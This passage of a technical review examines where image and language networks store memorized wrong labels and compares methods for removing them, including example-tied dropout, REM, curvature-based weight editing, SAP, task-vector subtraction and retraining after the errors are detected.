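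A wrong answer for the single pair (60, 70) doesn't fit this pattern because it requires a spike at one point, and a spike contains many frequencies. Liu and Lu therefore split each neuron's weights into the strongest frequency and the remainder. Even after training with 80% wrong answers, the network made of only the strongest frequencies was almost perfect on new pairs, while the full network did badly. The network made of the remainders kept much of the memorized noise and did poorly on new pairs. So the same neurons store both the rule and the exceptions, in different components of their weights.

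The two parts don't add up exactly to the original network. If the strongest frequency gives a neuron an input of 3 and the remainder gives −2, ReLU outputs 1 for the total, but 3 and 0 for the separate parts, which sum to 3. Some of the memorization may depend on such interactions, and neither part alone would show it.

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, had earlier found that separate neurons memorize wrong answers and solve new pairs. They used neurons that square their input and made 35% of the training answers random. After training, some neurons were strongly periodic and others were not. Removing the least periodic neurons first lowered accuracy on the wrong answers but left accuracy on new pairs high. Removing the most periodic ones first did the reverse.

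Liu and Lu found that the same selection helped under light noise, but much less than filtering frequencies did. Filtering also improved networks that square their input, which suggests that their neurons are not cleanly divided between the rule and the exceptions either. With enough noise, removing whole neurons evidently discards part of the rule along with the exceptions.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, studied a similar network trained with 10% wrong answers. They calculated that clean examples contributed nearly all of the weight growth in the 100 most periodic neurons. They also varied weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero during training. At a moderate setting, the network learned both the rule and the wrong answers. At five times that setting, it still learned the rule but forgot the wrong answers.

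Neither study shows which of the two layers matters more for the wrong answers, because the filter acts on the weights of both. Liu and Lu came closer with a transformer by keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output matrix and leaving all other weights alone. Wrong-label accuracy fell from 100% to 36.8%, while accuracy on new pairs rose from 76.8% to 87.8%. The output weights were thus necessary for most of the wrong answers, but the model still gave more than a third of them, far above the roughly 0.1% that ordinary error would produce with 113 possible answers.

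### First-layer weights in perceptrons

Kaltampanidis, Pechenizkiy and Pinson, in *On the Learning Dynamics of Label-Noise Memorization in ReLU MLPs* (2026), examined the first-layer weights of two-layer networks. On MNIST, the direction of a hidden neuron's incoming weight vector describes which pattern of pixels the neuron responds to, and the vector's length describes how strongly it responds.

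At first, wrong labels slowed the growth of the arrows but hardly changed their directions. Later, clean and mislabeled examples pulled the arrows' lengths and directions in competing ways. On MNIST, these pulls could balance before the network memorized the wrong labels, similar to the cancelling gradients that Maini and colleagues measured in ResNet-9. The researchers infer that a network can memorize without distorting its first layer much.

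If the first layer hardly changes during memorization, either the output weights must be mainly responsible for it or very small changes in the first layer must be enough. The outlier neurons in the addition model show that a change can be small in the overall pattern and still determine a particular answer. An average over the first layer's weights could easily miss such changes.

### From sums to images

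The wrong answers appear late, as probes also find in VGG-16. This also fits the results from the language classifiers, in which wrong labels took over later on tasks where the model generalized better, because the addition model generalizes almost perfectly. The model's dependence on the ordinary computation may have a parallel in the stitching experiments of Gupta and colleagues, where clean early layers removed much of an image network's memorization.

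Other features of these tasks make it doubtful that the results apply elsewhere. Every correct sum follows from one exact rule, so a model can memorize exceptions without disturbing its other answers. Images have no such rule, and memorization often harms accuracy on new images, as it did in the perceptron that Baygorrea and Gomes trained on MNIST. Du and colleagues mislabeled at most 10% of the training examples and expect generalization to collapse at higher rates.

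Sums also differ from photographs as inputs. Any single digit in 3536 + 4028 occurs in thousands of other training sums, so the model has to combine several digits to recognize this sum. A photograph may contain a smudge that no other training image has, and a network could attach a wrong label to that smudge alone. The spread of memory over many inputs may therefore be partly a property of arithmetic. The frequency filter is even harder to transfer to images, because nobody knows what the equivalent of a clean wave would be in image recognition.

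Liu and Lu write that their findings extend to MNIST, but their experiment there tests only the order of learning. They trained a three-layer network on the whole dataset at once, with 5% of labels wrong. After one epoch, it gave 10.9% of mislabeled digits their wrong label and only 2.9% of clean digits their correct one, so they conclude that it learned the wrong labels first. But a network with 2.9% accuracy whose errors were spread evenly over the nine incorrect digits would match the wrong label by chance (1 − 0.029)/9, or 10.8%, of the time. After the second epoch, when accuracy on clean digits was 46.3%, this chance rate was 6.0% and the measured rate was 6.5%. The network had memorized practically nothing, so the result no longer conflicts with the gradient argument of Stephenson and colleagues.

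In modular addition, wrong labels do take an early lead, which Wang, Yao and colleagues explain by a peculiarity of the task. Two correct sums that share their first number always have different answers, so they can't reinforce each other, whereas random answers sometimes match. On average, a mislabeled pair has the same label as about two other pairs that share one of its numbers, while a clean pair has only 0.2 such matches when 10% of the labels are wrong.

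The search for outlier neurons would transfer more easily, because it needs only two checkpoints and no known rule. In VGG-16, an experimenter could record each channel's activations for a mislabeled image of a bus at the epoch with the best test accuracy and again at the end of training. Restoring the earlier activations one channel at a time would show whether the wrong label depends on a few channels that respond differently to this image than to other buses, or on a general shift in how the network represents buses.

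## Confining wrong labels to neurons that can be switched off

Finding where a trained network stores wrong labels is hard, so Maini and colleagues also tried choosing the neurons in advance. They trained a ResNet-9 so that certain neurons would store whatever was specific to single examples, then switched those neurons off. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the network's accuracy in reproducing the wrong labels from 99.3% to 3.1%, although the method used no information about which labels were wrong.

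### Example-tied dropout

Ordinary dropout switches off a new random set of neurons at every training step. In example-tied dropout, the set depends on the training example and stays the same throughout training:

1. In every layer, a fixed share of the neurons, p_gen, is active for all examples.
2. Before training, each example gets a random selection of the remaining neurons, whose size depends on a second setting, p_mem. These are its tied neurons.
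3. Whenever the example comes up in training, its tied neurons are active together with the always-active ones. All other neurons output zero.
4. At test time, only the always-active neurons remain on.

Suppose a layer has 100 channels, 30 of them always active, and each image gets a fifth (14) of the other 70. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so each of the 70 channels is active for about 10,000 of them. Each image's combination of 14 is still practically unique. Clean and mislabeled images get their 14 channels in the same way.

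For example, a cat image might be labeled "dog". The always-active neurons, trained on thousands of other cat images, give it a score of 4 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". If the neurons tied to this image add 8 to the score for "dog", the network fits the wrong label, and the image then has little further effect on the weights. Switching off the tied neurons makes the network predict "cat" again.

The always-active neurons could in principle learn the wrong label too. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025), which adapted the method to language models, offers a reason why this happens less. Training on other examples partly overwrites what a network has memorized about one example, so the network keeps forgetting and relearning it. Tied neurons train on fewer other examples, so less of what they memorize is overwritten. In a test with one text that appeared every 40 steps, an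 ordinary model's loss on that text still swung widely late in training, while the swings were smaller in a model with tied neurons.

### Results on three image datasets

Maini and colleagues added example-tied dropout after each layer of a ResNet-9 and trained it with 10% wrong labels. They measured accuracy before and after switching off the tied neurons:

| Dataset | Clean training examples | Wrong-label accuracy | Test images |
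|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% → 90.8% | 99.3% → 3.1% | 79.3% → 82.7% |
| MNIST | 100% → 99.2% | 100% → 0.1% | 99.0% → 99.3% |
| SVHN | 99.9% → 95.8% | 99.6% → 1.4% | 89.5% → 89.6% |

On CIFAR-10, the remaining network misclassifies 17.3% of test images. If it treated mislabeled images like new ones, it would output the assigned wrong label for a ninth of that share, or 1.9%. It actually does so for 3.1%, which is about 155 of the 5,000 mislabeled images instead of the expected 96. The always-active neurons therefore still seem to hold around 60 wrong labels, slightly more than 1% of the total. The expected rate is about 0.1% on MNIST and 1.2% on SVHN, so almost no memorization remains on those datasets.

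The researchers did not report true-label accuracy, so we don't know how many mislabeled images returned to their correct class. The gain in test accuracy is also between two states of the same network, so it doesn't show that example-tied dropout produces a better classifier than ordinary training. In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) found that ordinary training did better under lighter noise. They corrupted 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or 2%, in three ways. Test accuracy averaged 88.0% with example-tied dropout and 89.9% for an ordinary network as large as the always-active part. They attribute the loss to the tied neurons contributing during training but not during testing.

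### How many neurons to leave on

The share of always-active neurons sets a trade-off between keeping clean examples and losing wrong labels. For CIFAR-10, with p_mem at 0.2, Maini and colleagues report these accuracies after switching off the tied neurons:

| Always-active share | Clean training examples | Wrong-label accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86.9% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 88.2% | 3.0% |
| 30% | 90.8% | 3.1% |
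| 40% | 91.7% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 93.6% | 4.7% |
| 60% | 95.0% | 6.9% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives the 90.8% and 3.1% figures for a share of 40%.) A larger set of always-active neurons can represent more of what is common to a class, but it can also memorize more. Up to a share of 40%, clean accuracy rises by almost five points while wrong-label accuracy hardly changes. Above that share, the always-active neurons start to memorize too.

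A small network might be unable to memorize, so the researchers also trained a ResNet-9 with only 40% of its weights. It still fitted 99.8% of the wrong labels. With ordinary dropout at a rate of 0.4, the figure was 99.5%. Ordinary dropout can lead a network to store a label in several neurons, as Morcos and colleagues pointed out. With example-tied dropout, the same neurons are active every time the image appears, so the label can depend on them.

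Switching off the tied neurons also made the CIFAR-10 network misclassify about 4,100 of its 45,000 clean training images, or 9%. According to the researchers, most of these were ambiguous, unusual, or already mislabeled in the original dataset. The method can't distinguish an oddly posed cat with the right label from an ordinary cat with the wrong one, because the network may have to memorize both. For someone who needs correct answers on rare cases, this may be a bigger problem than the average accuracy suggests.

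Accuracy was still higher on clean training images (90.8%) than on test images (82.7%). This suggests that the always-active neurons retain something specific to the clean training images, even though they have lost nearly all the wrong labels. A small memorized trace may be enough to make the network label an ambiguous picture of a cat correctly, but not enough to make it label a clear picture of a cat "dog".

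### Forced storage and ordinary training

These results show that a network can store wrong labels in neurons chosen beforehand, but not that ordinary training puts them in a few neurons. Dankers and Titov could likewise confine wrong labels to any one of three pairs of layers in language models, even though the models used many layers when all of them could be trained. If training can force the labels into any of several places, succeeding with one is little evidence of where ordinary training would put them.

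Each image is also tied to many neurons: in the example above, 14% of every layer's channels, which it may share with other images. In a ResNet-9 with 1,300 to 2,300 channels, that is roughly 180 to 320 channels per image, far more than the average of 5.1 that the greedy neuron search removed before a wrong label flipped. Example-tied dropout works whether a wrong label depends on five of these channels or all of them.

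After ordinary training, the neurons that memorize are harder to separate from the rest, as in the modular addition networks of *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence*. Ghosal and colleagues found that the difficulty depends on what a model has memorized. They trained language models on 100 short stories repeated 128 times, either as ordinary text or with random strings of tokens attached. They then used two methods to find the neurons behind the memorized text, and removed those neurons. One method was highly effective at removing the random strings but struggled with the ordinary stories. The researchers consider the random strings closer to label noise, so wrong labels may be easier to separate from general abilities than memorized prose, although the experiment contained no wrong labels.

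### Larger models

No one appears to have repeated the original experiment, with random wrong labels and example-tied dropout throughout the network, on a large model. The closest studies apply the method to correctly labeled examples.

*FairDropout* (Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2025) applied example-tied dropout to ResNet-50 and the language model BERT, using a single dropout layer instead of one after every layer. One task was to decide whether a person in a photograph has blond hair. Blond men make up about 1% of the training images, so a network can do well on average by treating men as not blond. Accuracy on the worst-classified group leveled off at around 45% with the tied neurons on, but was around 80% with them off. On a benchmark of five datasets, the method's gains in worst-group accuracy over ordinary training ranged from 2 points on chest X-rays to 20 points on birds against misleading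 backgrounds.

The trade-off was similar to the one in ResNet-9. When the share of always-active neurons fell from 50% to 20%, with p_mem at 0.1, worst-group accuracy on the hair-color task rose from 56% to 72%. Nanfack and Belilovsky point out that their method assumes the always-active neurons memorize less, which they did not test. Accuracy on blond men could also have improved because the network learned different general features.

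Ghosal and colleagues first tried a stricter kind of confinement, in which repeated texts could change only one set of neurons in a language model and all other texts could change only the rest. The model did worse on new text than an ordinarily trained model, and removing the first set of neurons made it worse still. This damage grew during training because the remaining neurons had adapted to working with the ones that were removed.

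Their final method is similar to example-tied dropout. All texts train a shared set of neurons, and each text also activates its own selection from a second set. In small models, 70% of the neurons in each fully connected part were shared, and each text activated 30% of the rest. Switching off the second set raised the loss on the repeated stories to about two thirds of its level in a model that had not memorized them. Accuracy on new text remained comparable to that of ordinary training.

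In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, switching off these neurons closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated text and the loss on new text. The removal of wrong labels in ResNet-9 was more complete, though loss on text and accuracy on labels are not directly comparable. The method also has to recognize a repeated text each time it appears. It tolerated errors in 10% of these identifications but worked much less well with errors in 50%. An image dataset with numbered examples doesn't have this problem unless it contains unnoticed duplicates.

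### When only some wrong labels are known

Example-tied dropout has to be in place before training starts. Often, someone finds wrong labels only after a network is finished, and finds only some of them. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, defined this problem. Let S_m be all the corrupted training examples and S_f the part of them that someone has identified. The share identified is

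α = |S_f| / |S_m|

Corrective unlearning starts from the trained network, the training data and S_f, and tries to remove the effect of all of S_m. It aims to correct the network's predictions on the kind of input that the corruption affects, without reducing accuracy on other inputs.

Research on unlearning began with requests to delete personal data. The data to be removed are fully known in that case, so the ideal solution is to train a new network without them, and other methods try to approximate this with less computation. When only some of the corrupted data have been identified (α below 1), the remaining data still contain corrupted examples, and a new network will learn the corruption again.

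Goel and colleagues tested this with two kinds of corruption. In the first, called poisoning, they added a small white pattern to 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and labeled all of them as the same class, so that the network learned to give that class to any image with the pattern. Retraining without the identified images didn't help until they had identified at least 80% of the 500 poisoned ones, because a hundred or so were enough to teach a new network the pattern. In the second, they swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs, and retraining helped steadily more as α increased.

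A method that shrinks selected weights removed the effect of the poisoned images when only 10% of them had been identified, but it did not help with the swapped cat and dog labels. A few weights were up to 800 times as important for the poisoned images as for the rest of the data, while the highest ratio for the swapped classes was below 200. Corruption that shares a single pattern may therefore be stored in fewer weights.

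Random wrong labels share no pattern, so a network trained on some of them can't learn to predict the others. Suppose 5,000 labels are wrong and someone has found half of them. A new network trained without those 2,500 examples can't memorize their wrong labels, but it can still memorize the other 2,500. Its wrong-label accuracy over all 5,000 would be a little above 50%, and would fall in proportion as more were found and removed.

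In *Forget or Fine-tune?*, Santana and Cordeiro (2026) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 20, 50 or 80% random label noise, then applied three unlearning methods using between 25 and 100% of the noisy examples. Test accuracy rose steadily as they used more of these examples, and even identifying only some of them brought substantial gains. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) says that existing methods degrade rapidly when α is below 0.8. That claim fits poisoning but is too broad for random wrong labels.

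### Redirecting corrupted data after training

Schoepf and colleagues classify unlearning problems by how much of the corrupted data has been identified and how regular the corruption is. Random wrong labels are the least regular, swapped classes are in between, and poisoning is the most regular. Example-tied dropout does well on irregular corruption even when none of it has been identified. It fails on poisoning because many poisoned images share a pattern, which the always-active neurons learn like any other feature.

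Their own method, REM, is meant to work in all these cases. It applies the idea of tied neurons to a network that has already been trained in the ordinary way:

1. Add new channels with random weights to each convolutional layer.
2. Train the original part away from the labels of the identified corrupted examples until it outputs fewer than 20% of those labels. This step uses none of the other data, so it can't teach the network the unidentified corruption again, but it damages general accuracy.
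3. Repair the damage by training the whole network on all the data, corrupted examples included. Each example activates its own random selection of the new channels, except that all identified corrupted examples share one selection. Throughout this step, keep pushing the original part away from the identified labels.
4. Remove the new channels.

In step 3, the network learns the corrupted labels again, but the new channels are supposed to absorb them. Let r_all be the loss on all training data with the new channels on, divided by its value at the start of unlearning, and r_f the same ratio for the identified examples with the new channels off. With the setting used in the experiments, the objective for one example of each kind simplifies to

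2·log(1 + r_f) − 2·log(1 + r_all)

The paper presents this as a loss, but the signs only make sense if training increases it. Increasing it raises the loss on the identified labels in the original part and lowers the loss on all labels in the enlarged network. The logarithm keeps the first effect from growing out of control, because the slope of 2·log(1 + r_f) is 2/(1 + r_f), which falls from 1 at the start to 0.2 once the loss reaches nine times its starting value.

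When random wrong labels haven't been identified, the method depends on step 2 erasing them as a side effect. The original part has already memorized these labels, and nothing directly trains it to forget them. Mislabeled images probably have small leads, so the general disruption may be enough to erase many of their labels. The new channels selected for each image can then store its label in step 3.

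Schoepf and colleagues report three runs of REM with ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, with random wrong labels, half of them identified. True-label accuracy on the mislabeled images was 77.2, 77.4 and 75.2%, and test accuracy was between 88.8 and 89.6%. The two accuracies should be about equal if no memorization remains, so REM fell about 13 points short. A new network that trained without the identified half and memorized the other half completely would reach only about 45% true-label accuracy on the mislabeled images.

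The other published figures are averages over the three kinds of corruption and ten shares identified, from 10 to 100%. For a ResNet-9 of half the usual width, they are:

| Treatment | True-label accuracy on corrupted examples | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Retraining without the identified examples | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| Example-tied dropout alone | 57.0% | 88.0% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |
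| Example-tied dropout, then REM | 83.3% | 88.1% |

REM took about 11% as long as the original training. It worked less well on a full-width network, where it raised average true-label accuracy from 15.2% to 65.4%. A wider network memorizes more of the corruption before REM is applied.

It is less clear how much the new channels contribute. When the researchers left out the redirection and repaired the network with ordinary training on the data not identified as corrupted, true-label accuracy averaged 77.3%, compared with 81.2% for the full method. Most of the improvement over the untreated network therefore came without redirection, although the researchers call it essential. The averages don't show whether the extra 3.9 points came from random wrong labels or from poisoning, where retraining on the remaining data does the most harm.

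The researchers also tested a four-block vision transformer on SVHN. REM reached true-label accuracy of 84.7%, compared with 80.3% for training the network away from the identified labels and 59.4% with no treatment. They expect REM to work on larger models because Ghosal and colleagues' related method did, but they did not test this. Santana and Cordeiro did not include REM in their comparison of unlearning methods.

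## Removing wrong labels by editing trained weights

Example-tied dropout and REM both remove wrong labels by training the network in a special way. It would be simpler to calculate corrected weights for a trained network, ideally in one step. Published methods of this kind change anything from the output layer alone to every weight in the network. None of them uses the rewinding, retraining or swapping experiments to choose which layers to change.

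### Replacing the output layer

The smallest of these edits replaces only the weights that turn the last hidden layer's activations into class scores. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, calculate new output weights from the noisy training set, without knowing which labels are wrong:

1. Run the training images through the network and record the last hidden layer's activations, h.
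2. For each class c, take all images with that training label, right or wrong, and find the single direction through the origin that captures most of their activations. Point it toward the side where the class average lies. This gives a vector v_c of length 1.
3. Use these vectors as the output weights and drop the constants, so that the score for class c is v_c · h.

Suppose the images labeled "dog" are 90 dogs and 10 mislabeled cats. The last hidden layer computes a number s, which is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. It also computes a separate number for each mislabeled cat, which is 3 for that cat and 0 for every other image. If the old output layer adds these numbers, a mislabeled cat scores −1 + 3 = 2 for "dog". In the new direction for "dog", s has a weight of about 1, but each separate number has a weight of about −0.03, because it is nonzero for only one image. The mislabeled cat now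 scores about −1.1 for "dog". If most images labeled "cat" are real cats, it scores about 1 for "cat", so the network correctly classifies it as a cat.

The layers below still compute a separate number for each mislabeled cat, but the new output layer gives it almost no weight. The edit can therefore succeed even if much of what the network memorized is in lower layers. It would fail if those layers had changed s to +1 for the mislabeled cat, because any output layer would then receive the same s for that cat as for a dog.

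Ketha and Ramaswamy tested the edit on perceptrons, small convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-18, all trained with 20 to 80% of the labels redrawn at random. In most cases, applying the edit later in training immediately raised test accuracy. The main exception was ResNet-18, which the edit made worse at low noise. The way the weights are calculated also matters, since an ordinary linear probe trained on the same activations and noisy labels usually did worse on test images than the new vectors. Ketha and Ramaswamy suspect that this is because the probe is trained to fit the wrong labels.

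The edit grew out of an earlier finding by Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025) in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. A probe on at least one layer nearly always classified test images better than the network that had memorized wrong labels. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the probe's accuracy was more than double the network's in the best case. But the best layers there were early ones, which an edit to the output layer can't exploit. A probe on the first of these layers was about as accurate before training as after, so it was partly using information that any layer with random weights passes on from the image.

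Both papers measure accuracy on test images. As in Stephenson and colleagues' rewinding experiment, a gain in test accuracy doesn't show how many of the wrong training labels the network no longer predicts.

### Removing weight components that few images use

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) measured this directly in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. They split a layer's weights into components and used the curvature of the loss to identify and remove those that matter to few images. Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction.

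For a single memorized image, some directions have very high curvature because a small change in the weights along them destroys the memorized answer. These directions differ from image to image, so their curvature is small when averaged over many images. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 10,000 images, and another has a curvature of 100 for one image and 0 for the rest. The first has an average curvature of 1 and the second 0.01. Directions with high average curvature should therefore matter for many images, while memorized labels should depend more on directions with low average curvature.

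Computing the full curvature of a large network is impractical, so the researchers use an established approximation. For a weight matrix W, they collect the activations that enter the layer and the gradients at its output. The main directions of the activations are v_j, with strengths μ_j, and those of the gradients are u_i, with strengths λ_i. The matrix can then be written as

W = Σ C_ij · u_i v_jᵀ, with C_ij = u_iᵀ W v_j

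and the estimated curvature of component (i, j) is λ_i · μ_j. The edit keeps the components with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total, and sets the other C_ij to zero. If the λs are 3 and 1 and the μs are 4 and 1, the four curvatures are 12, 4, 3 and 1, which add up to 20. To keep at least 75%, the edit retains the components with 12 and 4 and removes the other two.

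The test on wrong labels used a vision transformer with 12 blocks and 86 million weights, trained on ImageNet for 300 epochs with random labels on 10% of the images. The researchers estimated curvature from 10,000 training images. They computed the gradients using labels sampled from the network's own predictions, so this step doesn't need the dataset's labels. They then edited the fully connected parts of the first and last blocks, keeping 75% of the curvature. For comparison, they pruned the same blocks by singular value decomposition, which ranks components by their size in the weight matrix and needs no data.

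| Network | Wrong-label accuracy | True-label accuracy | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| Low-curvature components removed | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |
| Smallest components removed | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |

The edited network became more accurate on new images and closed nearly half of the gap to a network trained without added noise, which reached 77.2%. Some memorization survived, though. If the 3.5% holds for all of the roughly 128,000 mislabeled images, about 4,500 of them kept their wrong label. Ordinary error would account for only about 36, because a network with 1,000 classes and 71.7% accuracy would give an image a particular wrong label about 0.03% of the time.

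Pruning by size removed just as many wrong labels, so memorized labels may be easy to disrupt in general. We would expect this if the model scores them only slightly above the other classes. But the curvature ranking does less damage to everything else.

The researchers tried editing different blocks and chose the first and last because editing both worked best. That search requires knowing some of the wrong labels, even though the edit itself does not.

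The edit can also weaken useful abilities. Editing three layers of the language model OLMo-2 7B cut word-for-word repetition of memorized training passages from 99.9% to 3.4%, but it also lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 67.5% to 44.7%. In one case, the edited model wrote the same correct steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic also relies on narrowly used directions, whether or not the model has memorized the particular sums. An image classifier might similarly start to misclassify rare images that were correctly labeled in training.

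### Projecting every layer onto trusted examples

Kodge, Ravikumar and colleagues (2024), in *SAP*, avoid choosing layers by editing all the linear and convolutional ones. SAP stands for "scaled activation projection". It starts from the 1,000 training examples with the lowest loss, on the assumption that their labels are probably correct. For each layer, it finds the main directions u_j of the activations that these trusted examples send into the layer, along with the share σ_j of the total variation that each direction explains. It then shrinks the layer's response to each direction by the factor

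λ_j = α·σ_j / ((α − 1)·σ_j + 1)

where α is a setting that the user tunes. With α = 30,000, a value that worked well in many of their tests, a direction that explains 1% of the variation keeps 99.7% of its strength. One that explains a millionth keeps about 3%. If the layer uses such a rare direction to recognize a mislabeled cat, the edit nearly silences it. New weights W·U·Λ·Uᵀ build this shrinkage into the layer, where U contains the directions and Λ the factors.

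SAP needs the training data but no list of wrong labels. On CIFAR-10 with 25% of the labels wrong, it raised ResNet-18's test accuracy from 79.5% to 85.5%. A network trained only on the correctly labeled examples reached 92.5%, so SAP recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. On CIFAR-100 it recovered about a quarter, raising accuracy from 54.8% to 58.7%, compared with 71.0% for training only on correctly labeled examples. Fine-tuning the CIFAR-10 network on 5,000 examples known to be clean gave 85.2%, almost the same as SAP achieved without knowing which examples were clean.

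### Subtracting the effect of random labels

Sometimes the training data are no longer available. For this case, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, adapted task arithmetic, a technique that treats the weight change from learning a task as a vector that can be added or subtracted. They take a small set of images that the network hasn't trained on and give them random wrong labels. They fine-tune the network until it fits these labels, which changes its weights from θ to θ_proxy. The corrected weights are

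θ_new = θ − α·(θ_proxy − θ)

To choose α without clean labels, they find each image's nearest neighbours in the last hidden layer and prefer values of α that give neighbours the same predicted class. A penalty rules out networks that assign all images to a few classes.

Surprisingly, this works for random labels. The new images share no wrong-label pattern with the mislabeled training images, so the subtracted vector can't contain the association between one particular cat image and the label "dog". Mozafari and colleagues argue that it counteracts a more general effect of wrong labels on the weights. In a network trained with 60% wrong labels, they saw the classes move apart in the last hidden layer as α increased.

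They compared several corrections on CIFAR-10 with 40% wrong labels. SAP and ordinary fine-tuning received the same new images as the subtraction method, but with correct labels:

| Test accuracy | ResNet-18, random starting weights | Vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 60.0% | 72.7% |
| Subtracting a random vector | 9.9% | 73.5% |
| SAP | 67.1% | 75.4% |
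| Fine-tuning on clean labels | 69.2% | 79.7% |
| Subtracting the random-label vector | 65.8% | 81.6% |
| Trained without the wrong labels | 87.4% | 93.7% |

The random vector had the same length in each layer as the vector the researchers subtracted, so the direction of the edit matters. Better-pretrained ResNets recovered more of their lost accuracy, which they attribute to a cleaner separation between the weight changes for correct and wrong labels. On Clothing1M, a large set of clothing photographs with naturally occurring label errors, subtraction raised accuracy from 66.4% to 69.3%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 correctly labeled images reached 71.6%.

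SAP's weak results here don't contradict the original ones. Kodge and colleagues were able to choose the lowest-loss examples from the training set, and Mozafari and colleagues suspect that the method depends heavily on that choice.

### Finding the wrong labels and training again

The most effective repair so far is to train a new network instead of editing the trained weights. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) use the trained network to find the wrong labels in its training data, then train the new one without them.

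A network that has memorized a wrong label gives it a low loss, so the loss is no longer a good sign of an error. Li and colleagues look instead at how an example's gradient is distributed over the weights. For label y, the gradient of the loss is

∇ℓ(y) = −(1 − p_y) · ∇φ_y

where p_y is the probability that the network gives to the label, and φ_y is the label's score minus a weighted average of the other scores. As the network grows more confident, the factor 1 − p_y shrinks toward zero. Dividing the gradient by its total size removes this factor. If two weights have gradients of 0.2 and 0.3 at p_y = 0.5, and the same ∇φ_y at p_y = 0.999, the gradients fall to 0.0004 and 0.0006. In both cases, the weights receive 40% and 60% of the total.

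The search for errors works as follows:

1. Compute each example's gradient distribution under its training label, and average these distributions for each class.
2. Find the other class whose average the example resembles most, and recompute the example's distribution as if that were its label.
3. Flag the example if the new label fits better than the old one. A label fits well when the distribution is much more similar to that label's class average than to any other.

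An image of a cat labeled "dog" produces the activations of a cat but the error signal of a "dog" label, so its gradient distribution resembles that of neither class. If the image were labeled "cat", its activations and error signal would both match those of other cat images.

Li and colleagues tested their method on the noisiest set of labels in CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 labeled by human annotators. In this set, 40% of the labels are wrong, and a small pretrained vision transformer had fitted 99% of those. The method still scored a randomly chosen wrong label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one 96.5% of the time, compared with 75.7% when using the loss as the score. It also proposed the true class for most of the wrong labels.

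They then retrained from the same pretrained weights without the flagged examples. Test accuracy rose by an average of 11.5 points across 22 combinations of network and noisy image data. With 60% random wrong labels on CIFAR-10, the vision transformer's accuracy rose from 48.1% to 94.7%. Mozafari and colleagues' subtraction raised a larger pretrained transformer's accuracy from 53.7% to 77.7% at the same noise rate. The training details differ, but the gap is large enough that retraining looks like the better choice when the data and enough compute are available.

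Even this repair misses some wrong labels. In the transformer trained on the noisiest human labels, the search flagged 29.8% of the training set, and 97.5% of the flagged labels were wrong. But 40% of the original labels were wrong, so removing the flagged examples leaves a set in which roughly 16% of labels are wrong, and the new network can memorize them. The search also works much worse on text. Across nine language settings, it ranked a wrong label as more suspicious than a correct one only 72% of the time on average.

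Li and colleagues' search normally used gradients from the last four blocks. When they used only the output layer, the ranking was right 95.7% of the time after two epochs but 65.4% at the end of training, when the four blocks gave 95.8%. Memorization had removed most signs of the errors from the final activations but not from the blocks below. This shows where an error remains detectable, which may not be where the network stores the wrong label.

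Replacing the output layer may also have a limit. In these networks, when the assigned class was excluded, the final activations of at most 8% of mislabeled images were closest to the true class. New output weights could therefore hardly recover the true classes of most mislabeled images, even if they improved predictions for new images. Ketha and Ramaswamy's networks started from random weights and may behave differently.

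### Does the location of a memory show where to edit?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether finding where a language model stores a fact helps in choosing which layer to edit. To locate a fact, the researchers disturbed the words that named its subject, restored the activations of a few layers at a time, and checked which restorations brought back the correct answer. They then rewrote facts by editing the weights at different layers. Some layers were better to edit than others, but how much restoring a layer helped recover the answer barely predicted how well an edit there would work.

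In the additive example, suppose layers 1 to 3 together put "dog" 5 points ahead of "cat" for a cat image mislabeled "dog". An edit to layer 9 that adds 6 points to "cat" corrects the prediction, although layer 9 had stored nothing about this image. Editing layer 1 alone might remove only 3 points of the lead and leave the prediction wrong. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer stored the label, and knowing which layers stored it may not identify the best layer to edit.

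Dankers and Titov caution that their methods are better at ruling layers out than at singling them out, and the same caution applies here. On two tasks, they had to change most of a language model's layers to undo memorization fully, whereas Merullo and colleagues removed nearly all the wrong labels from a 12-block vision transformer by editing two blocks. The models differ, but the first block also feeds all the others. Changing it may leave associations in the middle blocks intact while removing the details that trigger them, as clean early layers did in the stitching example.

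Merullo and colleagues report that, in the vision transformer, the two blocks they edited were also where the components most clearly separated mislabeled images from clean ones. In the last block, the highest-curvature components responded more than twice as strongly to clean images as to mislabeled ones. A measurement made for editing may therefore help to choose which layers to edit, but this is one network, and they confirmed the choice by trying the alternatives.

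### Changed answers and erased memories

An edit can correct a network's answers without erasing what it memorized. In the example with layer 9, the first three layers still favor "dog" by 5 points, and anything that weakens the edit could bring the wrong label back. Dankers saw such remnants of memorization in the upper layers of language models after swapping the lower ones.

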